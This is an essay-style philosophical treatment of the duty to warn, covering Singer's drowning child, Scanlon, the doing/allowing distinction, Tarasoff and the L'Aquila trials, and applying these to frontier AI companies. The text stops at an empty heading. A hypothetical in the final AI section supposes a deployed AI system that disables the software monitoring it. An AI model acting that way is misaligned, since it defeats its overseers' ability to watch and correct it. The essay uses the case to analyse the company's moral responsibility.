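# The Duty to Warn of Known Hazards: Rescue, Harm Prevention and Catastrophic AI Risk

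## What a duty to rescue is and how a warning can discharge it

A duty to warn is a duty to tell people at risk, or those able to protect them, about a danger one knows of. Doctors have such duties when a patient carries an infectious disease, and most people would say that a driver who finds a bridge washed out has a similar duty to the drivers behind. Philosophers usually treat the duty to warn as an instance of the duty of easy rescue, which requires preventing serious harm to another when one can do so with little sacrifice. The warner is the person or organisation that knows of the hazard and must decide whether to speak. A warner's obligations depend on what a duty of rescue is and whether a warning can fulfil it.

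### The drowning child

The modern discussion starts with an example from Singer's (1972) *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond and seeing a child drowning in it. He could pull the child out, but his clothes would get muddy. Almost everyone agrees that walking on would be seriously wrong. Singer was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. He used the example to show readers in rich countries that they already accepted a principle by which their response to the crisis was wrong.

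Singer gave a strong and a moderate version of that principle. On the strong version, anyone who can prevent something bad from happening, without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, ought to do it. On the moderate version, anyone who can prevent something *very* bad, without sacrificing anything morally significant, ought to do it. Both require the rescue at the pond, since muddy trousers are not morally significant. They differ when helping requires a larger sacrifice. Suppose an engineer could save a stranger's life by reporting a fault, but would lose a good job for it. The moderate principle permits the engineer to keep quiet, because losing the job is morally significant, while the strong principle requires the report, because that loss is nowhere near comparable to a death. The strong principle also covers small harms, such as a twisted ankle that a shout would prevent,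 which the moderate one probably does not.

Singer thought the strong version was correct and accepted its consequences. It requires people to give until they reach the level of marginal utility, the point at which giving more would cause the giver or their dependants as much suffering as it relieved. That would leave the giver about as poor as the refugees. Singer offered the moderate version mainly as a principle no reader could reject, and argued that even this version would require people to give enough to slow down the consumer society.

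Both principles require only preventing what is bad, not promoting what is good. In explaining "comparable moral importance", Singer counted doing something wrong in itself as a sacrifice, along with losses. Even under the strong version, a warner who could speak only by breaking a solemn promise can therefore weigh that wrong against the harm the warning is meant to prevent.

Singer also denied that distance makes any moral difference. In his view, a child ten yards away and a stranger ten thousand miles away have the same claim to help, provided that help can reach them. In 1972 he had to argue that it could, and he pointed to relief workers who could direct aid in Bengal almost as well as a donor could direct it down the street. A warning can reach a distant stranger far more easily than food can, because a phone call is enough to deliver it.

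### One duty among several, or a consequence of something larger

Most philosophers accept a duty much less demanding than Singer's strong principle. In *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, Rulli and Millum (2014) state the standard duty of easy rescue, which applies when someone can prevent serious harm to another person with minimal sacrifice, and which binds all people simply because they are moral agents. T. M. Scanlon's rescue principle, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), goes a little further. Under this principle, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, when doing so takes "only a slight (or even moderate) sacrifice" (quoted in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*). Scanlon also takes account of what a person has given up in earlier rescues, which limits the total sacrifice required.

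Scanlon, a contractualist, holds that an act is wrong if one could not justify it to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. This supports a duty to rescue, because someone about to drown has a powerful objection to a rule that lets passers-by keep walking, and a passer-by has only a weak objection to a rule that makes them stop.

Scanlon's second principle, the Principle of Helpfulness, deals directly with information. By this principle, it is wrong to withhold, out of mere indifference, information that would save someone a great deal of time and effort in a life's project, even if that person is in no desperate need of it. Liao (2002), in a review of *What We Owe to Each Other*, objected that Scanlon never explains why rejecting the principle would be unreasonable. Liao also argued that if a rich person could buy a yacht for someone who dreams of sailing round the world, and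 would hardly notice the expense, buying it would be generous but surely not obligatory. The yacht example does seem to count against a general duty to be helpful. It counts much less against a duty to warn of serious hazards, because Liao allows that people may be obliged to help others obtain the universally necessary conditions of a good life, and staying alive is presumably one of those. Someone who warns of mortal danger can rely on the rescue principle without the Principle of Helpfulness.

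These principles overlap so much that *When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* describes a rough version of them, the "assistance principle", as common to a wide range of moral theories. The theories differ on why the principle holds, which leads them to different verdicts in some cases. Consequentialists judge acts by how good their outcomes are. They derive the duty to rescue from the good that rescues do, so the duty lapses whenever something else would do more good. Others treat it as one of several duties, alongside duties to keep promises or not to kill, each with its own weight.

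*The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* describes a case meant to separate consequentialists from their opponents. A passer-by sees a drowning child while hurrying to catch a weekly plane to direct a famine relief operation in Africa, which will stall without them. If they stop for the child, they will miss the plane and more people will die. If they must stop anyway, the duty cannot come from a requirement to minimise harm. A consequentialist can reply that the passer-by should catch the plane and that the contrary feeling is a fact about human psychology, or that "rescue the person in front of you" is a rule of thumb, which usually works because the immediate rescue is certain and the distant benefits are guesses. The article rejects both replies because the sense of a strict obligation to the child survives even when it is certain that walking on would save more lives. Not everyone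 will share that reaction, and it probably weakens as the number of famine victims grows.

A similar disagreement arises over warnings. A company scientist might know of a defect that threatens a few customers, but believe that keeping quiet now will preserve the chance to prevent something much worse later. A consequentialist would weigh the harms and might endorse the silence, but someone who thinks the customers have a right to be told would not treat that weighing as decisive.

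A moral view that recognises several duties can still be demanding. W. D. Ross, the best-known defender of such a view, recognised independent duties not to kill, lie or break promises. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, he also held that a person must produce the most good possible whenever doing so would violate none of these duties. Ross's view would therefore require much the same of a warner who has promised nobody secrecy as consequentialism would.

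*Rescue and the Duty to Aid* distinguishes a perfect duty to rescue, which requires a particular act, from an imperfect duty to help the needy, which requires a person to adopt helping as an aim but lets them choose how. If warning falls under the duty to rescue, someone who knows about a gas leak and stays silent cannot make up for it by donating to a burns unit.

*The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* defends the account of rescue that is hardest to apply to warnings. It treats rescue as a special duty of justice that arises from a direct physical encounter between two people. The victim has a right to rescue, and a bystander who cannot swim may use reasonable force to get a reluctant swimmer to help, such as threatening to throw an expensive camera into the sea. The duty would not ordinarily extend to distant strangers. But one reason the article gives for the importance of closeness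 is that it usually makes the victim *uniquely vulnerable* to the rescuer's decision, and the article concedes that this can also happen at a distance. Its example is a drone operator who spots someone in peril through a remote camera and has the only drone in the area. A warner who alone knows of a hazard is in much the same position, so even this account leaves some room for a duty to warn distant strangers.

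### How telling can be rescuing

The rescuer at the pond pulls the child out directly, whereas a warning prevents harm only through what its hearers do, such as leaving the building, taking the medicine or shutting the valve. A warning can therefore fail in two ways that a direct rescue cannot.

*Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* (Voorhoeve 2007) adapts a case of Scanlon's in which a warning can fail either because someone never receives it or because of how she reacts to it. Officials must remove hazardous material from a town, and anyone who goes outdoors that day will risk lung damage. If the officials send a standard warning, it will reach everybody, but one resident, Curious, will be so intrigued that she goes to look at the excavation and ruins her health. Scanlon remarks that she would have been better off if nobody had told her. The officials can instead send more vivid warnings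 that even Curious will heed. These cost more per leaflet, so the campaign will miss another resident, Walker, who will take his usual stroll and suffer just as badly.

Voorhoeve reports that people commonly prefer the standard warning, because Curious could have avoided her injury and Walker could not. He rejects the stronger view, held by some, that a person who knowingly ignores a warning has no complaint at all. He thinks it gives too little weight to protecting people from their own unwise choices. If he is right, a warner who can foresee that people will ignore a notice has some reason to write a better one.

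Clinicians have long worked with duties of this kind. The best-known legal statement is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the complaint, in August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the university's hospital in Berkeley that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to help confine him. They took Poddar into custody but released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to detain him. No one told Tatiana or her parents about the threat, and Poddar killed her on October 27.

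The court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This is strictly a duty to protect, and warning the victim is one way to discharge it. Depending on the case, a therapist might instead tell others likely to alert the victim, notify the police, or do whatever else is reasonably necessary. The therapists in *Tarasoff* had notified the police. The court did not find anyone liable, but it let the parents amend their complaint to claim that the therapists should also have warned Tatiana or her family. Justice Mosk, who dissented in part, doubted that the law should require more than the call to the police.

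The therapists' side argued that predictions of violence are wrong more often than they are right, and that patients will not speak freely to a therapist who may repeat what they say. The court answered that the risk of unnecessary warnings was "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. It contrasted a warning with confinement, which requires much firmer proof because it takes away a patient's liberty. To protect confidentiality, it told therapists to disclose only what was necessary to avert the danger, and to do so discreetly.

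The same problem arises with contagious and inherited diseases. The Supreme Court of California relied on older decisions that held doctors liable when they diagnosed a contagious disease and failed to warn the patient's family. Rulli and Millum add genetic risk, where a clinician may have to tell relatives about a condition they could share. For both kinds of warning, they require that the relatives be able to do something about the threat. Information that nobody can act on may still be worth having, but giving it does not count as a rescue.

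Rulli and Millum count all these as duties of rescue, and they use them to argue that such duties can require more than a trivial sacrifice. In the United States, a doctor who breaches confidentiality may face civil or even criminal liability under privacy law, but is still expected under medical ethics to give the warning. However, Rulli and Millum also say that professionals have more demanding duties than other people because of their profession's history, an implicit contract with society, and their choice to take the role. A psychiatrist's duty to warn might be stringent for those reasons, in which case it shows little about how much an ordinary bystander must sacrifice. The court in *Tarasoff* drew a similar distinction. It said that the common law imposed no general duty to warn people endangered by a third person, only a duty on those with a special relationship to the dangerous person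 or the potential victim. It held that the campus police had no such relationship to either. The clinical cases do establish that warning someone can be a way of rescuing them.

### Where the pond stops being a guide

Hazards from technology are seldom as clear-cut as the pond case. For example, an engineer at a battery manufacturer might see test results suggesting that some of the company's cells may catch fire in people's homes.

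The child in the pond will almost certainly drown, but the batteries may never burn, and the engineer may have misread the tests. Rulli and Millum define rescue as averting threats of *near-certain*, serious harm, so much of what a warner does is not quite rescue by their definition. The passer-by can also see the child, whereas nobody can say which customers own the bad cells. Disputes over the "rule of rescue", the tendency to put identifiable victims first, are about whether being unidentifiable weakens the customers' claim.

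Wading into a shallow pond is sure to save the drowning child, whereas a recall notice will miss some owners and be ignored by others. The rescuer also only gets muddy clothes, while the engineer who warns of a defect may lose a career and the company a great deal of money, possibly over a false alarm.

Finally, the passer-by is alone, whereas forty colleagues may have read the same test report as the engineer. Singer thought that the presence of others makes no difference, since no one would feel less bound to save the child on noticing other people standing around the pond doing nothing. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* instead places the duty on the group when several people could carry out a rescue, and the group must then share out the task fairly. If the others refuse to cooperate, a willing member has a strong moral reason to act, and perhaps a humanitarian duty, but the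 victim has no right against that person in particular. By analogy, if two people borrow a car together and accidentally damage it, and one refuses to pay for his half of the repair, the other may have reason to pay the whole bill but does not owe it. The analogy seems weaker when a life is at stake and a warning from one person would be enough. If all forty colleagues wait for the group to decide who should speak, the customers may get no warning, just as if one callous person had known of the hazard and kept quiet.

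The pond example is also simplified in less obvious ways. The child did nothing foolish, and no other children are nearby who might jump in expecting to be rescued. Public warnings, however, sometimes change the behaviour of people other than those they are meant to protect.

Artificial intelligence raises all these difficulties together. The companies that develop AI systems are often the first to learn what the systems can do and how people are using them, so outsiders depend on them for warnings. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 over a deadly school shooting that February. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to tell law enforcement about the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, which staff had flagged as dangerous. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT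 Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in a separate suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Both cases resemble *Tarasoff* because they involve one dangerous person and a small number of victims. Some people who build or study advanced AI also fear a loss of control over the systems themselves that would endanger everyone.

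### Weighing a warning

With so many things varying at once, it helps to have a way of setting them side by side. Let *p* be the chance that the harm comes if no one warns. Let *e*, the efficacy of the warning, be the share of that harm which the warning would avert. Let *N* be the number of people who would suffer it. The expected harm averted is then

p × e × N.

We weigh p × e × N against *c*, the burden on the warner, and *k*, the burden on everyone else, for example from a false alarm. If the harm is death, we can express both burdens in lives and check whether p × e × N is greater than c + k. Walker and Curious show why *e* is usually below 1. *e* is negative if the warning would make matters worse.

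Suppose a neighbour smells gas outside a flat where four people are asleep, and there is a 1 in 50 chance that the gas will ignite and kill all four if nobody wakes them. Then *p* is 0.02 and *N* is 4. Knocking will probably work, but a heavy sleeper may not hear it and someone half awake may switch on a light, so we assume *e* is 0.9. The expected harm averted by knocking is 0.02 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.072 lives.

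Knocking means a broken night for the sleepers and a call-out for an engineer. One way to express an inconvenience in lives is to ask how large a risk of death a sensible person would run to avoid it. Say the neighbour would accept a risk of one in a million to avoid five minutes on a cold landing, which makes *c* 0.000001. Say the four sleepers and the engineer would each accept a risk of one in 100,000 to be left in bed, which makes *k* 0.00005. Together the inconveniences come to 0.000051 lives, and the expected benefit of knocking is about 1,400 times as large. The figures are invented, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. With everything else fixed, knocking would be worthwhile as long as the chance of an explosion was above about 1 in 70,000.

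A consequentialist decides by this comparison alone, provided it counts every effect that matters and no other use of the warner's time would do more good. On this view, the warner should speak if the left side is larger and stay quiet if the right side is larger, regardless of who the people are or how the hazard arose.

For everyone else it is one part of the test. They may think that a loss to the warner should count for more in the warner's own decision than the same loss to a stranger, or that it matters whether staying silent about a hazard one helped to create counts as doing harm or allowing it. They may agree with the court in *Tarasoff* that a special relationship creates a duty that strangers do not have. Some of the losses from giving a warning may also be hard to express as a number of lives. *When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* distinguishes costs to the person who helps, costs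 to the person helped, and costs relative to ideals, and it is hard to see how the neighbour, or anyone, would put a number on the last kind.

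## Whether keeping silent counts as allowing harm or as doing it

Philosophers distinguish doing harm, which means bringing it about, from allowing harm, which means failing to prevent it. Most philosophers who reject consequentialism think that doing harm is harder to justify, a claim called the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. If the doctrine is true, how great the burden of warning must be to excuse someone's silence depends on whether that silence counts as doing harm or allowing it.

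*If This Is My Body* (Woollard, 2013) gives two cases that show how large the difference between doing and allowing harm can be. In both, a snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he drives straight to hospital. In one, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but would then reach the hospital too late. In the other, the boulder is blocking the road, and Bob can get past only by pushing it down the slope on to Victor. Most people think that Bob may drive on in the first case but may not push the boulder in the second, even though he will die in either case if he doesn't.

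If silence only allows harm, it may be excusable when warning would require a moderate sacrifice, such as losing a job, at least on views less demanding than Singer's strong principle, but if silence is part of doing harm, a person may have to warn others even if doing so would ruin them. The distinction matters much less when warning requires almost no sacrifice, because the duty of easy rescue then requires it anyway.

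The distinction between doing and allowing harm is not the same as the distinction between action and inaction, so silence does not count as allowing harm merely because a silent person does nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives Philippa Foot's example of an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up, and Jonathan Bennett's of a donor who lets a child starve by telephoning a lawyer to cancel a payment. Intention does not settle whether someone does or allows harm either, since a driver can kill someone without noticing and an heir can let a child drown on purpose.

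### Sequences, barriers and belongings

Foot thought of harm as the end of a sequence of events, and distinguished four ways a person can be related to that sequence. One can initiate it, sustain it when it would have stopped, enable it by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it, or forbear to prevent it. Foot counted initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing as allowing it. Doing harm violates a right against interference (a negative right), while allowing harm violates at most a right to aid (a positive right), and Foot held that negative rights are generally stronger.

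Warren Quinn looked instead at a person's most direct contribution to the harm. If it is an action, the person does harm, and if it is an inaction, the person usually allows it. He made an exception that bears on anyone who operates a machine. Suppose you are on a train to save some people from drowning, and you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want it to take you to the people drowning. Quinn held that you kill the person on the track, because you want the train to keep moving and its movement kills them. If you had let it run for some other reason, and had not minded if somebody else stopped it, you would only have let the person die.

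Quinn also tried to explain why negative rights are stronger than positive ones. He argued that if others could injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you stood to lose, your body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that this does not show why the protection should depend on the distinction between doing and allowing, because giving priority to rights over the upper half of the body would also leave people some say over what happens to them.

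Woollard's account is meant to fill that gap. She asks whether a fact about the agent's behaviour is part of the harmful sequence or only a background condition for it. If a boulder rolls downhill and kills Victor, its rolling is part of the sequence, whereas the absence of a wall is a background condition. Removing a barrier is harder to classify, and Woollard thinks it depends on whose barrier it was. If Bob's own car is in the boulder's path and he drives it away, he only stops helping, so he allows the harm. If the car is Victor's, Bob takes away protection that Victor had provided for himself, so he does the harm.

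On this view, doing harm intrudes on what belongs to the victim, and a duty to prevent harm intrudes on what belongs to the agent, because it requires the agent to use their body or property for someone else. Woollard argues that nothing would really be ours without some protection against both. She accepts that this protection has limits, and that a driver may have to take a heart attack victim to hospital even if this seriously damages the car. A duty to warn is a slight intrusion by comparison, since it requires a person only to speak, although the consequences of speaking may be much more serious for them.

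### Whether the distinction matters

In James Rachels's best-known pair of cases, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and watches him die. Rachels thought Jones no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, he calls this the Equivalence Thesis and accepts that it conflicts with common intuitions, which he suspects may express only prejudice, selfishness or conditioning.

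Frances Kamm finds a difference between Smith and Jones. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if doing so would somehow bring the child back. Quinn replies that the distinction between doing and allowing harm concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and that two unjustified acts can be equally bad even if one kind is easier to justify. Shelly Kagan, who criticizes the distinction himself, objects to generalizing from one pair of cases to all others, because a factor that makes no difference in one case may make a large difference in another.

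None of these replies does much to defend Jones, who could easily have saved the boy and wanted him dead. Someone who conceals a hazard in the hope that it will kill has as little defence. But most people who keep silent about a hazard are protecting a job or a business and would be glad if no one were hurt.

Kagan himself attacks attempts to define the distinction between doing and allowing harm. On one natural test, an agent does harm if the harm would not have happened had the agent never existed. Kagan imagines a new king who refuses food to his younger brother, who then starves. Without the king, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so by this test the king kills him, although the king plainly only lets him die. If the test is instead whether the harm would have happened had the agent reacted differently, every case of allowing harm counts as doing it. Woollard's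 account avoids this difficulty because it depends on how a person's behaviour is connected to the harm.

Bennett proposed that a person does harm if most of the ways they could have moved would not have led to it, and allows harm otherwise. The number of alternatives has no obvious moral importance, so most people conclude that, on his account, doing harm is no worse than allowing it. Bennett thinks the moral difference depends on how hard the harm was to avoid, and would therefore judge a person who withholds an easy warning as harshly as one who commits an equally avoidable killing.

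In Howard-Snyder's counterexample to Bennett, an assassin named Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, stands ready to shoot him if Sassan hesitates. Most of what Sassan could have done would have left Victor dead, so by Bennett's test he merely allows Victor's death, yet he obviously kills him. If Bennett has misdescribed the distinction between doing and allowing harm, his argument that it is morally unimportant loses much of its force. His point about difficulty still holds, and it counts against anyone who keeps quiet when speaking would be easy.

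### A crack in the bridge

Suppose an engineer out walking notices a deep crack in a bridge that strangers built and own. She tells nobody, and the bridge later falls with a bus on it. The theories agree that she allows the harm. In Foot's terms, she forbears to prevent the collapse. Her most direct contribution is an inaction, as Quinn requires for allowing, and on Woollard's account her silence is only a background condition. Bennett's test gives the same result, since almost nothing she might have done that day would have saved the bus. Her silence could be excused if warning someone would have required a serious enough sacrifice.

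Now suppose that she built the bridge, carefully, and discovers the crack years later. If she stays silent, she still fails to stop something already under way, but if the bridge falls, something she built will have killed the passengers. Philosophers call this letting oneself do harm. The standard example is someone who poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the victim before tea.

In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh uses two variations, taken from Jason Hanna, to show that a poisoner's failure to warn her victims lies somewhere between doing and allowing harm. If the poisoner can either warn her one victim or save two strangers from drowning, it seems she ought to warn the victim, whereas someone who would merely be allowing harm either way ought normally to save the two. But if she can reach two victims only by running over a stranger trapped in the road, it seems she must not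 run the stranger over. Failing to warn is therefore easier to justify than killing someone now.

Unruh concludes that letting oneself do harm is an unusual kind of allowing harm, and is harder to excuse because one's own agency is involved. She suggests that people who wrongfully impose a risk on others acquire special obligations to them. This fits the poisoner better than the careful builder, who wronged nobody by building the bridge. But Unruh thinks the intuition persists even if the poisoner meant no harm and only hid the poison in the one safe place. She credits Woollard with another explanation, that a demand for help intrudes less on a person who is herself part of the threat. This applies to the builder whether or not she was at fault.

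Ingmar Persson suspects that the idea is self-indulgent, because it asks people to care more about keeping their own hands clean than about how many others die. This objection has some force when the builder must choose between saving her own victims and saving a larger number of strangers, but little when her only reason not to warn is to protect her reputation.

### When the builder has called it safe

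Suppose next that, before she found the crack, the builder told the town the bridge was sound. Drivers who might have inspected it or taken the longer road now cross without thinking. Their caution was a barrier against harm, and her assurance removed it.

Under Foot's scheme, the assurance is a case of enabling, and therefore of allowing. Samuel Rickless defends treating the removal of a barrier this way, while Quinn and Bennett count every such removal as doing harm. Jeff McMahan counts the removal as allowing only if the person who removes the barrier also provided it, and it either needs her continued effort or has not yet started to work. The drivers provided their own caution, so by his test the builder does harm. Woollard's rule gives the same result. Her examples are cars and parachutes, but a person's caution seems to belong to them at least as securely as a car does. Christian Barry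 and Gerhard Øverland put enabling in its own category. They hold that people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it.

On most of these views, the builder who stays silent after finding the crack lets herself do harm in two ways, through the bridge and through her earlier assurance. If she repeats the assurance, she is no longer just silent. But an assurance contributes to a death only if it changed what somebody did, and that can be very hard to show.

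Whether keeping silent counts as allowing harm or as doing it was a central issue in the trials that followed the earthquake at L'Aquila, in central Italy. Imperiale and Vanclay (2019), in *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, reconstructed the events from more than 1,100 pages of trial documents. Small earthquakes had shaken the area since October 2008, and an amateur seismologist was predicting a large one. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, called a meeting of leading scientists in the city for 31 March 2009. He told a regional councillor by telephone that the meeting would be a media move, meant to reassure people.

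The scientists agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that stronger tremors were unlikely. One of them, Franco Barberi, added that a big earthquake would hit L'Aquila sooner or later. But broadcasters showed an interview from earlier that day in which Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said that there was no danger, that the tremors were favourably discharging energy, and that people should drink a glass of Montepulciano rather than worry. Early on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. The prosecution argued that 29 of them had stayed at home that night when they would otherwise have gone outside, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*.

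In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. He held, among other things, that the scientists should have corrected any misleading information from the department. An appeal court cleared the scientists in November 2014. It ruled that only the department was responsible for informing the public, and that nobody had proved the scientists knew of any plan for a public statement. It reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Scientific American reports that it acquitted him over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13. Italy's supreme court confirmed the outcome a year later.

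The appeal court in effect treated the scientists like the passing engineer and De Bernardinis like the builder who had called the bridge safe. The comparison is loose, since nobody knew that the earthquake was coming. But the scientists had known for years that many of the city's buildings were weak, and the committee did not assess that danger. Imperiale and Vanclay think the scientists escaped conviction only because Italian regulations never defined a proper risk assessment. They also report that two of the scientists telephoned Bertolaso that evening and told him the meeting had gone as instructed. A scientist who knowingly lent his authority to a campaign of reassurance would be morally closer to De Bernardinis than the verdict suggests.

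Civil courts have disagreed about causation. One ordered the government to pay €8 million to 30 plaintiffs because De Bernardinis's words had influenced how residents behaved, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families*. ANSA's *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths* (2024) reports that judges in another case blamed seven students for their own deaths. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake* says those judges attributed the deaths to the students' decisions and not to the committee's reassurances. That reasoning would be convincing if the students had ignored the officials and made up their own minds, but it is much less convincing for anyone who stayed indoors because an official had told them there was no danger.

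### When the builder silences her staff

Finally, suppose that several of the builder's employees have seen the crack and are about to tell the town, and she forbids them to mention it. Hanser (1999), in *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People From Being Saved*, argued that acts like this need a category of their own. In his view, preventing someone from being saved is a way of doing harm and infringes one of the victim's negative rights, but it is morally on a par with letting die. If he is right, Foot and Quinn cannot explain why killing is worse than letting die by saying that negative rights are stronger, because some infringements of negative rights are no worse than letting die.

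Treating the prevention of a rescue as equivalent to letting someone die seems too lenient for the builder. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hanser treats them as equivalent only when other things are equal, and thinks that preventing a rescue is worse than merely allowing harm if the person withholding the resources the victim needs doesn't own them. In McMahan's example of this kind, someone jumps from a burning building, a firefighter puts a net underneath, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away. McMahan counts that as killing. A warning that employees are ready to give is much like the firefighter's net.

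The builder might answer that her staff found the crack during working hours with her instruments, so the knowledge is hers and she is only declining to share it. That would be a fair answer about a trade secret, but it is hard to accept about a danger she created, when the people who know of it want to speak. Rickless would say that we condemn the jumper's enemy because of his malice, and that without it he would only be allowing a death. But even if the builder has no malice and only wants to save her business, her order still seems much worse than the passing engineer's silence.

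We have some reason to distrust these reactions. Fiery Cushman and colleagues found in experiments that people's moral judgment of an act affects whether they classify it as doing or allowing harm. Readers who already disapprove of the builder may therefore be quicker to say that she did the harm. Even so, her order, unlike her own silence, closes off the other ways the town might have heard.

### What the common law requires

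Courts in common-law countries, where much of the law comes from earlier judgments, draw several of the same distinctions. *Recognizing the Importance of Remoteness to the Duty to Rescue* (Lake, 1997) describes the usual American rule that nobody has a general duty to rescue a stranger, even by giving a risk-free warning. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, gives the example of a bystander who says nothing as a blind man is about to step in front of a car. The bystander is not liable. In 1898 a New Hampshire court remarked that someone who would not lift a baby off a railway line might be a "moral monster" but would owe no damages.

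The main exceptions depend on how the defendant is connected to the danger or the victim. *Tarasoff* relied on a special relationship. The *Restatement* also imposes a duty of reasonable care on a person who realises that their own earlier act has created an unreasonable risk, even if they could not have foreseen it at the time. It imposes the same duty on a person who takes charge of someone helpless. Separate rules forbid preventing a third party from giving aid. The passing engineer would therefore probably not be liable. The builder would have a duty to act once she realised the crack was dangerous, and she could also be liable if she silenced her staff.

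Courts have sometimes applied such exceptions narrowly. In *Osterlind v. Hill* (1928), a Massachusetts court found no liability when a man rented a canoe to two drunk customers and one of them drowned after clinging to it for half an hour and shouting for help. Lake points out that the owner did more than fail to help, since he had supplied the canoe.

Lake also finds that courts often do impose a duty when a helpless person is isolated and one defendant controls the only effective means of rescue and can use it with little burden. He extends this to information by analogy. If someone knows that an act of mass destruction threatens a very large number of people, those people are in a "remote place" from the information that might save them. The analogy describes the position of outsiders who depend on a company's private test results, but it is not an established rule.

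### A company that knows its own system is dangerous

A frontier AI company, which develops the most capable AI systems, will usually be in the builder's position. Suppose its tests show that a system already in use sometimes disables the software that monitors it, and the company tells no one. It made the system and is still running it. Unruh argues that a company can count as letting itself do harm if it has enough causal influence and persists over time in a way that makes it responsible for its earlier actions. The company's silence is then harder to excuse than a bystander's. Public assurances that the system is safe and nondisclosure terms that keep employees from speaking would each make it harder still to excuse. If the company leaves the system running because it wants the revenue, the case also resembles Quinn's train example.

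A company can still make a serious case that its silence only allows harm. Suppose its system could give a terrorist usable instructions for making a pathogen. The terrorist would still have to decide to make the pathogen and release it. Woollard notes that we do not typically say a person has done harm when the sequence leading to it "ran wholly through another's independent will". The company would then resemble a shopkeeper who sells a knife and later learns what the customer intends. Selling the knife was not an act of doing harm, so the shopkeeper's silence does not complete such an act, and he has only the same duty as anyone else who knows of the plan.

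The company's case is stronger still if the harm would come from a rival's system. If its researchers repair a flaw in their own model and realise that a competitor's model has it too, they are in the position of someone who notices a crack in a stranger's bridge. This defence differs from the claim that a rival would have built the same system anyway, which helps the company no more than Baxter's presence helps Sassan. The company can also argue that its findings belong to it, so keeping them private is like Bob's refusal to put his own car in front of the boulder.

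The defence based on rivals seems right for harms that rivals' systems cause, provided that the company did not supply the flawed component or vouch for its safety. The defence based on users is weaker. A terrorist who could not have made the pathogen without the system's step-by-step help did not act *wholly* independently of it, though Woollard deliberately leaves open how much moral weight such independence should carry. The defence also does not cover a system that causes harm unprompted, because no human choice then comes between the product and the victim. Some uncertainty remains about how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to the designers and users of machines because, as Woollard has argued elsewhere, this depends partly on conventions that society has yet to settle.

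The company's employees may be in a different position from the company itself. Unruh imagines a city council that bought faulty railway switches years ago and now declines to replace them. The council lets itself do harm, whereas a pressure group that could have forced it to act, but took no part in the purchase, only allows harm. Similarly, an engineer who joined an AI company last month and reads an alarming test report did not help build the system. The prospect of moderate hardship might excuse her silence but not her employer's, and a colleague who trained the system and signed off its safety report would have to accept greater hardship to give a warning.

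## Which costs of warning count

Philosophers disagree about how much hardship a person must accept to save someone else, and about which losses count as hardship. A company that warns of a fault in its product may lose income that depended on customers not knowing about it. It is not obvious that this loss excuses staying silent.

### How much a rescuer must give up

Many bioethicists follow Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who hold that the duty applies only to rescues that "would not present very significant risks, costs, or burdens" to the rescuer. Rulli and Millum take this to mean that the cost must be minimal. The wording seems looser, since a lost promotion or a month of hostile meetings is more than a minimal burden but perhaps not a very significant one.

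Clinicians' duties to warn are one reason to think this limit is too low, and Rulli and Millum give another. They imagine a man who can safely save a child caught on a railway line, but only by pushing his expensive sports car into the path of the train. Many people think he must do it, although losing the car costs him far more than muddy trousers would. Barry and Øverland (2011), in *How Much for the Child?*, argue instead that nobody is generally morally required to bear more than a moderate cost, even for a child who is about to die in front of them, and that the cases which seem to demand much more need a separate explanation.

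The sports car may also mislead us about what makes a loss large, because how far a loss disrupts a person's life seems to matter more than its price. Someone who can afford such a car can probably live comfortably without it. If the man's choice instead involved the van he earns his living with, fewer people would be sure that he must destroy it, even if it were worth a tenth as much.

This makes "moderate" hard to define. Valentini (2019), in *Arguing for assistance-based responsibilities*, objects that Barry and Øverland defend their limit by appealing to our intuitions about imaginary rescues, and that such intuitions cannot establish which costs are moderate. The objection applies equally to the sports car. An engineer who would lose her job for reporting a fault needs some account of why people may keep things for themselves while others are in danger.

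### Reasons that require and reasons that permit

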